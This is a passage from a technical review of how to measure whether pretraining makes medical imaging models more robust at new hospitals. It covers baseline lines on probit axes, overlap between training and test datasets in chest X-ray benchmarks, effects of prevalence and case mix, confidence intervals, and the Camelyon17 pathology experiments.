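β(x, y) = expit(w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b)

where x and y are the two internal accuracies, expit is the inverse of the logit, and the fit determines w₁, w₂ and b. The mixtures supply models with many different combinations of x and y. Leaving them out of the fit usually made little difference, but in one comparison it doubled the average prediction error for the mixed models, from 1.47 to 2.91 points.

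The largest changes came in a comparison of ImageNet models with networks trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web images. The LAION networks were zero-shot models, meaning they classified the test images without training on the task. The fit used 107 models, including 14 trained only on LAION. The last two columns show the average effective robustness of those 14, in percentage points.

| External test set | R², ImageNet test set only | R², both test sets | Effective robustness, ImageNet test set only | Effective robustness, both test sets |
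|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt test set | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R, drawings and other renditions | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, sketches | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet, household objects in unusual positions | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.2 | +1.8 |

Averaged over the four test sets, effective robustness fell from 6.0 points to zero for the LAION models and from 2.6 to 0.8 for the YFCC models. Shi and colleagues also tested ImageNet models on three CIFAR-like external sets, where an apparent advantage of 2.6 points shrank to 0.04 once they added an ImageNet test set to the CIFAR-10 one.

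A second predictor can never lower R² on the models used for the fit, so models left out of the fit are a better test. For downloaded LAION networks, adding the second test set reduced the average prediction error from 22.6 points to 2.6. Their average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it was still 7.5 on the renditions, which is hard to dismiss. But the second test set barely helped for networks that Shi and colleagues had fine-tuned on ImageNet. The average error fell from 3.6 points to 3.3 for those pretrained on LAION and from 2.4 to 2.2 for those pretrained on YFCC. Most pretrained medical models are fine-tuned, so a second test set may help them just as little.

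Effective robustness has a narrower meaning on the plane than on the line. Suppose a network is trained for its task and tested internally at hospital A, and pretraining on scans from hospital B improves its performance at hospital C. The network may lie above the line, which is based on A's test set alone. The plane also uses the network's score at B, which may already predict its result at C, leaving no effective robustness. A hospital choosing between two models with equal scores at A would want the comparison with the line, while a researcher asking whether the pretraining method adds anything beyond good performance on both training sources would want the comparison with the plane.

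The method also needs labels for the same task in both datasets. Two chest X-ray collections can share a label such as pneumothorax (air around the lung), but ImageNet has no tumour labels, so it cannot provide a second internal test set for a tumour detector pretrained on it. The method does not work for models whose training data is secret. Shi and colleagues also assume that the two internal sets resemble each other more than either resembles the external one. They warn that pretraining data may overlap the external test set, which would make that set less external.

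Shi and colleagues don't recommend replacing the line with the plane for models that share one training dataset. The two methods can rank such models differently, and their rankings of the LAION models on ImageNet-V2 were negatively correlated.

### Which public chest X-ray datasets are external

In chest radiography, the same test set can easily be internal for one model and external for another. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) originally compared eight models, and a later revision compares ten on seven public datasets and five hospital cohorts. The public datasets are CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14, IU-Xray and MIDRC from the United States, PadChest from Spain and VinDr-CXR from Vietnam. The table sorts these datasets by the training data that Xu and colleagues list for each model.

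| Model | Public datasets in its training data | Public datasets that count as external |
|---|---|---|
| X-Raydar | None; trained on X-rays from six UK hospitals | All seven |
| CheXzero, BioViL-T, MedKLIP, MAVL | MIMIC-CXR | The other six |
| PsPG | Described only as the "CheXpert / MIMIC-CXR family" | Probably the other five |
| DenseNet, ResNet | ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, PadChest, IU-Xray | MIDRC and VinDr-CXR |
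| CheXagent | About 28 public datasets, not named individually | Unclear |
| CheXagent-AutoGluon | CheXpert for its classifier, added to CheXagent's image encoder | Unclear, but not CheXpert |

Different names for the same dataset can hide an overlap between training and test data. The DenseNet and ResNet come from the software library described in *TorchXRayVision* (Cohen, Viviano and colleagues, 2021). Their training list includes "OpenI", the same collection of 7,470 images that Xu and colleagues call IU-Xray. For ChestX-ray14, the benchmark uses labels from a later re-reading by Google, but relabeling images that the networks trained on doesn't make those images external. It is less certain that the networks trained on VinDr-CXR. The library includes it, but Cohen and colleagues state only that these networks trained on as many datasets as were available at the time, so its place in the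 table depends on Xu and colleagues' list.

On PadChest, the benchmark's only Spanish dataset, ResNet had the highest specificity of any model, 0.48, at a threshold that catches 95% of positive cases. MAVL, which had not trained on PadChest, came fourth with 0.40. The comparison is therefore between an internal result for ResNet and an external one for MAVL. It may be even less fair because Xu and colleagues scored 62,838 PadChest images and list no official test split, so some of those images may well have been in ResNet's training set.

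The five hospital cohorts, from China, Japan and Germany, are external for all ten models. One of them, TAIX Ray, became public in February 2026, and the newest model dates from 2024, so none of the models can have been trained on it. Specificity was lower on these cohorts than on the public datasets by 0.15 for DenseNet, 0.13 for MAVL and 0.09 for MedKLIP.

For MAVL and MedKLIP, six of the seven public datasets were already external, so their gaps are not simply performance drops from internal to external data. One internal dataset could hardly account for a gap of 0.13, and differences in patients, findings and labelling probably explain much of it. DenseNet had trained on five of the seven, so familiarity with the data more plausibly explains part of its gap.

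Fitting a single line to all ten models would have the fault Shi and colleagues describe. If MIMIC-CXR supplied the internal score, that score would be internal for at least seven models but external for X-Raydar, so the line would tend to predict too low a score for X-Raydar at a new hospital. A proper test of pretraining would need models trained from scratch on the same cases as each pretrained model.

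### Fine-tuned, linear-probe and zero-shot versions

The same pretrained network can also produce several points on the plot, depending on how much it learns from the task data. Fine-tuning usually updates the whole network, a linear probe trains only the final layer, and a zero-shot model uses none of the task's training cases.

Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-pretrained networks and CLIP in some of these forms, always comparing them with the line for models trained only on task data.

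| Version | CIFAR-10 | Satellite images | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet networks, fine-tuned | On the line | On the line | A different line |
| CLIP, linear probe | Above the line | Close to the line | Not reported |
| ImageNet networks, zero-shot | A separate, higher line | Not reported | Not reported |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Slightly above the line | Not reported | Not reported |

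The fine-tuned networks deviated from the from-scratch line only on the wildlife camera images. That fits Miller and colleagues' conjecture about camera angles, because satellites always look down and varied viewpoints would help less there. On the wildlife images, the line also depended on weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small. Fine-tuned networks that used weight decay tended to lie above those that didn't, although the best networks on both test sets used none. A medical comparison should therefore report such settings, and ideally vary them, before attributing a shift in the line to pretraining.

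For the ImageNet zero-shot test, Miller and colleagues used ImageNet networks without further training and grouped ImageNet's classes to match those of CIFAR-10, treating more than 100 breeds as "dog". Because these networks had not been trained on CIFAR-10, training gave them no advantage on its original images over the rebuilt set. Their accuracy dropped less on the rebuilt set than the usual line predicts, but it still dropped somewhat. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that the usual drop comes partly from training on the original data and partly from the new images being harder for current methods.

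For a zero-shot medical model, the home hospital's test set is also not internal in the ordinary sense, because the model never trained on that hospital's cases. The model may sit above the from-scratch line only because it lacks the advantage that the other models gained on this test set by training at that hospital. Fine-tuning it there may give it the same advantage and move it onto the line.

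Each version therefore needs its own point, with its own internal and external score. Averaging the versions could hide large differences between them. With ImageNet as the only internal test set, Shi and colleagues found that zero-shot LAION models had an average effective robustness of +6.0 points, while LAION models fine-tuned on ImageNet averaged −1.3. A third version, which averaged the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks, reached +8.3. Miller and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which pretrained models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness as fine-tuning went on.

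## Allowing for differences between cohorts and for small samples

Even with well-chosen comparison models and a proper internal test set, an external score can change for reasons other than the model's robustness. The new hospital may have fewer patients with the disease, milder cases or poorer images, and its doctors may define the disease differently. The baseline line accounts for these differences only if they affect all models with the same internal score equally. Scores also vary by chance, often by more than the effect under study.

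### When the disease is rarer at the new hospital

Prevalence is the share of patients in a test set who have the disease. It affects accuracy because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

The two invented models below have the same accuracy when half the patients are diseased, but not when a tenth are.

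| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy at 50% prevalence | Accuracy at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.815 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.935 |

If prevalence is 50% at the home hospital and 10% at the new one, A's accuracy falls by 6 points and B's rises by 6, although each model's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Because their internal accuracies are equal, any baseline line predicts the same external accuracy for both, so B's effective robustness is 12 points higher than A's. If B were pretrained and A trained from scratch, this difference would look like a large benefit of pretraining.

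A and B could even be the same network. A classifier usually gives each image a score, and a threshold turns that score into a yes or no answer. If the scores of diseased and healthy patients are normally distributed with equal spread, a network with an AUC of 0.96 can have A's sensitivity and specificity at a low threshold and B's at a higher one.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured this effect on 30 medical classification tasks. They resampled the test images until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Accuracy differed from its value on a balanced test set by up to 0.18, or by up to 0.41 after they recalibrated the networks' output probabilities. A two-class model that ignores the image and always chooses the more common class could gain 0.41, because it is right 50% of the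 time on a balanced set and 91% of the time at ten to one.

The simplest remedy is to report sensitivity and specificity separately, then combine them using the same prevalence for both cohorts. Weighting them equally gives balanced accuracy, which is 0.875 for A and B at both hospitals. To estimate how often a model will be right on its own patients, a hospital should use its own prevalence instead.

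### AUC and changes in case mix

AUC compares diseased patients with healthy ones, so the number in each group doesn't affect its expected value. It can still change between cohorts if the patients within either group differ.

Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains when a change in the patient population should affect AUC. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms or the appearance of the image. If only the frequency of disease changes, diseased patients look the same as before and AUC stays the same. In prognosis, a patient's present characteristics influence a later outcome, so a population with different characteristics usually gives a different AUC. Van Amsterdam found that, across 1,170 published validations of cardiovascular prediction models, AUC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones.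 Only 16 of those validations were of diagnostic models, however, so the evidence for them is thin.

An imaging diagnosis also covers cases of very different severity. Suppose 70% of the tumours at the home hospital are large and 30% are small, while at the new hospital 40% are large and 60% are small. The overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for large and small tumours, weighted by these shares. For two more invented models, this gives:

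| Model | AUC, large tumours | AUC, small tumours | AUC at home | AUC at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.926 | 0.872 |
| N | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.926 | 0.902 |

Neither model has become worse at recognising either kind of tumour. N seems more robust by 3 points because it was already better on small tumours at the original hospital, and the new hospital has more of them. The new hospital therefore has a good reason to choose N, but the difference doesn't measure how either model handles a new scanner. The baseline line can't remove the difference, because M and N have the same internal AUC.

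Comparing the models separately on large and small tumours would reveal the cause. When many characteristics differ at once, reweighting the patients is more practical. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues) proposes a reweighting method to separate the effects of sample characteristics from a failure to generalise.

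AUC also does not depend on the threshold. If a new scanner lowered every score from model A by half a standard deviation, the ranking of patients and the AUC would not change. But at the original threshold, A's sensitivity would fall from 0.95 to 0.87 and its specificity would rise from 0.80 to 0.91. A hospital using A at that threshold would miss more than twice as many cases, so it needs to know the sensitivity and specificity at that threshold as well as the AUC.

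Differences in labelling can change any of these scores. The labels of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) chest X-ray collection came from software that read radiology reports, and were not always accurate, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA)'s *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*. If 5% of a test set's labels are wrong at random, a model that is right about 90% of patients will have a measured accuracy of only 86%. Two hospitals may also disagree about what counts as abnormal, so a model that follows its training hospital's definition perfectly can still score lower at the other. Image difficulty can matter even more, as the rebuilt ImageNet test sets showed.

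### A chest X-ray model that improved at a new hospital

A real study shows how misleading a model's own change in score can be. In *Generalizable Inter-Institutional Classification of Abnormal Chest Radiographs Using Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pan, Agarwal and Merck (2019) trained DenseNet and the smaller MobileNetV2 to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays. They trained each design separately on the NIH collection and on X-rays from Rhode Island Hospital, then tested all four resulting networks at both sites. The table combines their AUCs with the cross-site values Ridley reported in *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data*.

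| Network | Trained on | AUC on NIH test set | AUC on Rhode Island test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | NIH | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| DenseNet | Rhode Island | 0.855 | 0.960 |
| MobileNetV2 | NIH | 0.893 | 0.917 |
| MobileNetV2 | Rhode Island | 0.847 | 0.951 |

The NIH-trained DenseNet improved from 0.900 internally to 0.924 at Rhode Island, so its performance drop was negative. But the same design trained on Rhode Island's own X-rays reached 0.960 there, 0.036 higher. The Rhode Island test set was apparently easier, which raised the NIH-trained network's score by more than the change of site lowered it.

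A reference model trained at the external site makes it possible to split the drop into two parts:

performance drop = (home model at home − local model at the external site) + (local model at the external site − home model at the external site)

The first part reflects how hard each site's test set is for a model trained there, and the second is the loss from training elsewhere. For the DenseNet trained at NIH, the drop is −0.060 + 0.036 = −0.024. For the one trained in Rhode Island, it is 0.060 + 0.045 = 0.105. The two networks lost similar amounts from training elsewhere, even though the first gained accuracy at the external site and the second lost more than 10 points.

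Pan and colleagues calculate their reported falls of 3.6% to 5.2% relative to the locally trained networks. For example, the Rhode Island MobileNetV2's AUC of 0.847 on the NIH test set is 5.2% below the NIH-trained network's 0.893. It is 10.9% below the Rhode Island network's own AUC on its internal test set.

The reference is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a local model may have had more training cases or cleaner labels, and may have learned shortcuts that work only at that hospital. The NIH's automatic labels could explain part of the 0.060, because wrong test labels lower every network's AUC. Part of the loss from training elsewhere may come from different definitions of "abnormal".

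The reference model also cannot replace the baseline line. Ten networks trained on NIH data might all score 0.036 below their local counterparts and still lie exactly on one line, with no effective robustness. The reference model shows only how much a network could still improve at the new hospital. To find out whether pretraining reduces the loss from training elsewhere, researchers would have to train both the pretrained and the from-scratch design at both hospitals.

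### How clinical prediction research handles the same problem

Clinical prediction models estimate a patient's risk from information such as age, symptoms and blood tests. Researchers in that field have developed ways of deciding whether a change in AUC (often called the c-statistic there) comes from the patients or from the model.

Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, propose three steps:

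1. Measure how much the patients in the two cohorts differ.
2. Measure the model's performance in the external cohort.
3. Interpret the second result in light of the first.

The first step is to train a second model, called a membership model, to predict which cohort each patient came from. Its inputs include the original model's predictors and the outcome. An AUC near 0.5 means the cohorts are hard to tell apart, so the external test mostly checks reproducibility, which is whether the original model works on more patients of the same kind. The higher the AUC, the more the test checks transportability, which is whether the original model works on different kinds of patients.

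They also compare the spread of predicted risks, measured on the logit scale. A cohort with a mixture of very low-risk and very high-risk patients is easier to sort than one in which everybody has a similar risk. Debray and colleagues applied both measures to a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg veins:

| Cohort | Patients | With a clot | AUC of membership model | AUC of diagnostic model |
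|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 1,295 | 22% | – | 0.79 |
| Validation 1 | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Validation 2 | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Validation 3 | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The diagnostic model did best in the two cohorts that differed most from the development cohort. Both had a wider spread of predicted risks, so we would expect AUC to increase. The first validation cohort was nearly indistinguishable from the development cohort, and its 0.03 drop in AUC could be due to chance, given standard errors of 0.01 and 0.02.

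Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, introduced benchmark values that quantify this comparison. The most useful one here is the AUC that a model should have in the new cohort if all its predicted risks are correct. Suppose half the patients in a cohort have a true risk of 10% and the other half 90%. A model that predicts these risks perfectly has an AUC of 0.90. If the true risks are instead 30% and 70%, a model that predicts them perfectly has an AUC of only 0.70, because the patients' risks are closer together.

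*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) calculates the benchmark for a real cohort by drawing an artificial outcome for each external patient, with probability equal to the patient's predicted risk, and computing the AUC of the predictions against these outcomes. The benchmark is the average AUC over at least 100 repetitions. The difference between the development AUC and the benchmark measures the effect of case mix, and the difference between the benchmark and the observed external AUC measures the effect of errors in the predictions themselves.

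In one of their simulations, AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 in a cohort with less varied patients, but the model was still valid because the benchmark was also 0.88 to 0.89. In another, the new patients were more varied, which raised the benchmark to 0.96. The model had therefore deteriorated, even though its AUC stayed at 0.92.

Nieboer and colleagues found the same two patterns in real data, using a model for death after head injury with a development AUC of 0.71. In one external cohort the AUC was 0.68 and the benchmark 0.69, so case mix accounted for most of the drop. In another the AUC was almost the same, at 0.69, but the benchmark was 0.77. Case mix can also raise the AUC. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a head-injury model whose AUC rose from 0.740 to 0.779 in a second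 trial, largely because the patients were more varied.

Van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues (2016), in *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, derived a formula that gives the benchmark without random draws. They also proposed a calibrated version, which first adjusts the predictions to the outcomes in the external cohort, so it reflects both the case mix and how well the model's predictions still work there.

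Unlike the baseline line, the benchmark needs no comparison models. It can show that a model has deteriorated even when every similar model has deteriorated just as much and effective robustness would be zero. But it can't show whether a pretrained model held up better than an ordinary model with the same internal performance. It also depends on reliable risk estimates, which neural networks often don't provide without recalibration. An overconfident network's predictions are too spread out, which makes its benchmark too high.

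Images pose a more serious difficulty. A patient's age is the same at any hospital, but a blurrier scanner can make a network less certain about every image. Its predicted risks would then bunch together and lower the benchmark, so a failure caused by the scanner would look like a change in case mix. A membership model trained on the images could lead to a similar error by distinguishing the scanners rather than the patients. The membership model should instead use characteristics such as age, sex and tumour size, measured in the same way at both hospitals.

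A sensible approach is to compare models using the line, estimate the remaining loss using a locally trained reference, and check the case mix using patient characteristics. In clinical prediction, Nieboer and colleagues use a close equivalent of the locally trained reference, refitting the model on the external patients to estimate the best AUC it could have there.

### How large an error chance can produce

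A measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of independent patients. For an accuracy of 0.90 in 500 patients, the standard error is 1.34 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.6 points. That is wider than many reported robustness gains. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 3,500 patients.

AUC can be even less precise when few patients have the disease. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, simulated hospitals with 200 patients each, about 31 of whom had the outcome. The AUC measured at one hospital had a standard deviation of about 0.05, which gives an interval of roughly ±9 points.

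Comparing two models on the same patients reduces the error in the estimated difference, because a case that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Suppose a from-scratch model has an accuracy of 0.90 and a pretrained model has an accuracy of 0.92, each measured in 500 patients. If the models were tested on separate groups of patients, the interval for the difference would be about ±3.5 points. If they were tested on the same patients, and only the pretrained model was right for 20 of them and only the from-scratch model for 10, the interval would be ±2.1 points. The 2-point advantage would then still be just compatible with no difference.

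Effective robustness also contains error from the internal score, and the slope of the baseline line can magnify that error. The invented model Q had an internal accuracy of 0.95, an external accuracy of 0.93 and an effective robustness of +1.9 points. If each test set had 500 patients, the external score would be uncertain by ±2.2 points. The internal score would be uncertain by ±1.9 points, which becomes ±3.0 points in the predicted external accuracy. The combined uncertainty in effective robustness would be about ±3.7 points, twice the effect, even if the line were known exactly.

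Some of this error cancels in practice. If the internal test set happens to contain easy patients, the comparison models score too high as well, and the line moves with them. A paired bootstrap takes this into account. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new test sets from the existing ones:

1. Draw patients at random from the internal test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all. Do the same for the external test set.
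2. Keep all of a patient's images together.
3. Score the pretrained model and every comparison model on these same samples.
4. Refit the baseline line and recalculate effective robustness.
5. Repeat perhaps 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing patients instead of images matters because images of the same person resemble each other. The 30,000 X-rays in the RSNA dataset come from only 12,274 patients, with up to 75 from a single patient. Treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow, and the problem is far worse when thousands of tissue patches come from a few slides.

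Even a correct bootstrap can give unreliable confidence intervals when the test set is small. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested common methods for computing confidence intervals on 24 medical imaging tasks, with 19 models for each type of task. Reliable intervals required between a few dozen and several thousand cases, depending on the score and the method. Averages that weight every class equally needed more cases than averages that pool all cases, presumably because equal weighting gives rare classes a large influence on the result.

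### Uncertainty in the baseline line

Resampling patients doesn't show what would have happened with other comparison models. For a line fitted to k models on probit axes, the standard error for predicting one more ordinary model is

s × √(1 + 1/k + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where s is the typical distance of the models from the line, x is the new model's probit-scaled internal accuracy, xᵢ are the comparison models' values and x̄ is their average. The first term under the root is the ordinary scatter of individual models. The other two are the uncertainty about the line's height and slope, and the last one grows as x moves away from the average.

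Suppose 20 comparison models have an average probit value of 1.0 (an accuracy of 0.84), a standard deviation of 0.3 and a typical distance from the line of 0.05. At Q's internal accuracy of 0.95, the 95% range for an ordinary model is about ±1.9 points of external accuracy. Q's advantage is no larger than that, so an ordinary model could plausibly have done as well. This calculation assumes that the 20 models were trained separately. Training the pretrained model several times with different random starts also helps, since a single run may have been lucky.

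Random errors in the internal scores cause a more systematic problem because they flatten the fitted line. At an accuracy of 0.90 in 500 patients, the standard error is about 0.08 on the probit scale. If the comparison models' true values have a standard deviation of 0.4, the slope shrinks by only about 4%. If the standard deviation is 0.1, with most models between 0.88 and 0.92, the slope could shrink by more than a third. These are upper limits, since errors shared by all models shift the points together without changing the slope. A line that is too flat underpredicts external accuracy for the most accurate models, so it tends to make a pretrained model appear to have effective robustness that it doesn't have. Larger internal test sets and a wider range of comparison models reduce this bias, but the patient bootstrap doesn't.

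### AUC and Dice on the probit scale

The probit scale suits AUC fairly well. If the scores of diseased and healthy patients follow normal curves with equal spread, and d is the distance between the centres in standard deviations, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

With equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients and the best threshold, accuracy is Φ(d/2). A shift that reduces d by the same proportion for every model therefore produces a straight line on probit axes for both accuracy and AUC, but the two measures can drop by different amounts. If d falls from 2.5 to 2.0, accuracy falls by 5.3 points (from 0.894 to 0.841) and AUC by 4.0 (from 0.961 to 0.921). An effective robustness of 2 points in AUC is therefore not the same as 2 points in accuracy, and each measure needs its own baseline line.

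That justification doesn't apply to Dice, which measures overlap and isn't a proportion of correct answers, so there is no reason to expect its trend to follow the normal curve. Individual Dice scores of 0 or 1 also have no finite probit value, so only the average across patients can go on a probit axis. Researchers can check which axes (ordinary, logit or probit) give the straightest line for the comparison models, but they should choose before looking at the pretrained model's result.

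Dice also depends strongly on the size of the structure. If a model's outline of a spherical tumour is one voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) too small all the way round, Dice is 0.84 for a tumour with a radius of 10 voxels but 0.68 for one with a radius of 5. A model will therefore get lower Dice scores at a hospital whose patients have smaller tumours, even if it draws boundaries just as precisely there.

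The error of an average Dice score depends on how much the score varies between patients, so the formula used for accuracy doesn't apply. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and 100 patients, the 95% interval is about ±0.029. As André and colleagues point out, testing more patients makes the average more precise but does not reduce the variation between patients. A model with an average Dice of 0.85 may still miss some tumours completely.

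## Checking whether internal accuracy predicts external accuracy: the Camelyon17 pathology experiments

Effective robustness measures how far a model's external accuracy is from the line that relates internal to external accuracy in ordinary models, so it means little if those models don't follow a line. They follow one closely on rebuilt photograph benchmarks, but not on Camelyon17-WILDS, which tests tumour detectors on tissue from an unfamiliar hospital.

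### How to check for a line

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that comparison models typically lie 0.5 probit units from their fitted line. Where the line predicts an external accuracy of 0.85, about 95% of ordinary models would score between 0.52 and 0.98. A pretrained model that scored 0.93 would have an effective robustness of +8 points, but many ordinary models would score at least that high.

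Researchers can check for this problem using only the comparison models, ideally before they look at the pretrained model's result:

1. Plot the models on probit axes and mark each one's architecture, amount of training data, training time and random start.
2. Look at how much external accuracy varies among models with nearly the same internal accuracy.
3. Leave out one architecture at a time, refit the line to the others, and record how many points it misses by on the models left out.
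4. Fit a separate line within each architecture and each training run, to see whether the slopes agree with the overall one.

An effective robustness value deserves attention only if it is clearly larger than the line's usual misses on models left out of the fit.

R² is a quicker summary, but it has no agreed cutoff and can make a poor fit look good. Converting it to √(1 − R²) helps because this gives the scatter around the line as a share of the scatter around the average. For ImageNet-V2, with an R² of 0.996, that share is 6%. With an R² of 0.40, it is 77%, so knowing a model's internal accuracy removes less than a quarter of the uncertainty about its external accuracy.

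The shape of the plot is informative too. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, list four shapes that an earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues had found, and add a fifth:

| Shape of the plot | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Rising line | A mild shift, so whatever helps internally also helps externally |
| Vertical line | Several solutions fit the training hospitals equally well, but only some work elsewhere |
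| Flat line at low external accuracy | A shift so severe that nothing carries over |
| No clear trend | Several possible solutions, on a task where internal accuracy varies as well |
| Falling line | Features that help at the training hospitals mislead the model elsewhere |

### The Camelyon17 task

The slides in Camelyon17-WILDS are digitised sections of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. A model sees a small square patch, 96 pixels on each side, and has to decide whether the central 32-by-32 area contains any tumour. Miller and colleagues used three sets of patches, each with equal numbers of tumour and tumour-free examples:

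| Set | Patches | Slides | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 302,436 | 30 | Three, with 10 slides each |
| Internal test | 33,560 | The same 30 | The same three |
| External test | 85,054 | 10 | One other |

The external hospital differs mainly in how it stains and scans its tissue. The internal test patches come from the same slides as the training patches, so the internal test measures how well a model recognises tumour elsewhere on a slide it was trained on. This is easier than recognising tumour in a new patient at a hospital in the training data.

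### How the line failed

Miller and colleagues trained a range of networks and simpler classifiers from scratch, with several random initializations. Among models with 95% internal accuracy, external accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. They then varied the training to see what might restore a linear relationship between internal and external accuracy.

| Training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
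|---|---|---|
| From scratch, trained to the end | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| From scratch, stopped at the best internal validation score | – | 0.77 |
| From scratch, stopped at the best score on a separate external validation set | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned to the end | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random colour changes to the training images | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging ten runs should remove most of the random variation between runs, yet R² barely changed, so that variation can't be the whole explanation. Some kinds of model apparently do consistently worse at this hospital, for reasons that their internal accuracy doesn't reflect.

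Stopping at the best internal score helped much more, and Miller and colleagues don't know why. They compute the internal scores on the benchmark's internal validation set, so they seem to have used the same patches to select each checkpoint and to score it. With more than 33,000 patches, this reuse probably inflates the scores only slightly, and it is hard to see how it could produce so large a jump.

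ImageNet pretraining did not restore the linear relationship between internal and external accuracy. With an R² of 0.05, a line fitted to these networks predicts external accuracy about as well as their average does, so this plot can't show whether ImageNet pretraining adds effective robustness on Camelyon17. The low R² also doesn't prove that pretraining made external accuracy more erratic, because R² also falls when internal accuracies are close together.

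The colour changes imitated the differences between hospitals' slides. They raised average external accuracy and reduced its variation, which suggests that sensitivity to stain colour causes much of the scatter. External accuracy still swung widely in single runs. All the networks trained this way had fairly high internal accuracy, and Miller and colleagues caution that the tight trend may not hold for networks with lower internal accuracy.

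A line fitted to the networks trained from scratch with colour changes might still serve as a baseline for testing whether pretraining adds anything for a developer who already uses colour changes, provided the pretrained network gets them too. It couldn't show the benefit of pretraining over ordinary training.

A change in the pattern of noise could also explain the failure, since it breaks the linear relationship between internal and external accuracy in the Gaussian account, but nobody has shown that this is the cause on Camelyon17.

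### Many patches from few slides

The external test set has 85,054 patches, but they come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide share tissue, stain and scan. A network that handles one slide's colours poorly can therefore misclassify thousands of patches.

If the patches were independent, an external accuracy of 90% would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.2 points. But if a model's accuracy varies between slides with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for ten slides is about ±7 points, and more patches from the same slides would hardly narrow it.

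Miller and colleagues tested the effect of such similarity on photographs, where they could control it. They reduced CIFAR-10 to aeroplanes and cats, then filled a 10,000-image test set with randomly altered copies of a few images from each class. The relation between internal and external accuracy was very poor with one or two original images per class and much tighter with 100 or more, with R² rising from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training set weakened the relation far less, and R² was 0.89 even with only two original training images per class.

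This makes the small number of test slides a plausible cause of the scatter on Camelyon17, though the evidence doesn't come from tissue images. A direct test would measure the same networks on many more slides from the external hospital to see whether the scatter shrinks. Even if it does, a network that scores 50% on the current ten slides is still useless for those patients, however well it scores on other slides.

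### When external accuracy falls as internal accuracy rises

Teney and colleagues examined the variation among models and found that those with higher internal accuracy tended to have lower external accuracy. They started from ten DenseNet-121 networks that the benchmark's creators had trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, from scratch, so the features it extracted from a patch stayed fixed. They used ten new random starts per network and trained for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models.

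The experiment compares last layers on top of the same features. Teney and colleagues call the first stage "pretraining", but they don't compare pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch.

The ten original networks had similar internal accuracy but quite different external accuracy, as in Miller and colleagues' plot. But among the retrained versions of almost every network, external accuracy fell as internal accuracy rose. Training the last layer for longer raised internal accuracy slightly and lowered external accuracy, while the layer's random initialization made little difference.

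The internal differences were very small, and in some cases the pattern was visible only on an enlarged plot. To get a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained 24 last layers at a time with an extra penalty for being alike:

total loss = classification loss + λ × Σ ∇gᵢ(h)·∇gⱼ(h)

Here h is the list of features for a patch, and ∇gᵢ(h) measures how sensitive classifier i's highest class score is to each feature. The sum runs over all training patches and all pairs of classifiers. Its terms are large when two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way, so the penalty pushes them to rely on different features. Among these models, external accuracy rose to a peak and then fell as internal accuracy increased.

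#### How a falling line can arise

Teney and colleagues' explanation is that some features are reliable everywhere, while others are informative only at the training hospitals. A simplified numerical example shows how this produces both the rise and the fall. Suppose a model estimates a quantity by taking a weighted average of two independent readings. One reflects cell shape and has an error variance of 1 at every hospital. The other reflects stain colour and has an error variance of 0.25 at the training hospitals and 4 at the new one. If the stain reading has weight w, the expected squared error is (1 − w)² + w² × the stain reading's variance.

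| Weight on stain colour | Error at the training hospitals | Error at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
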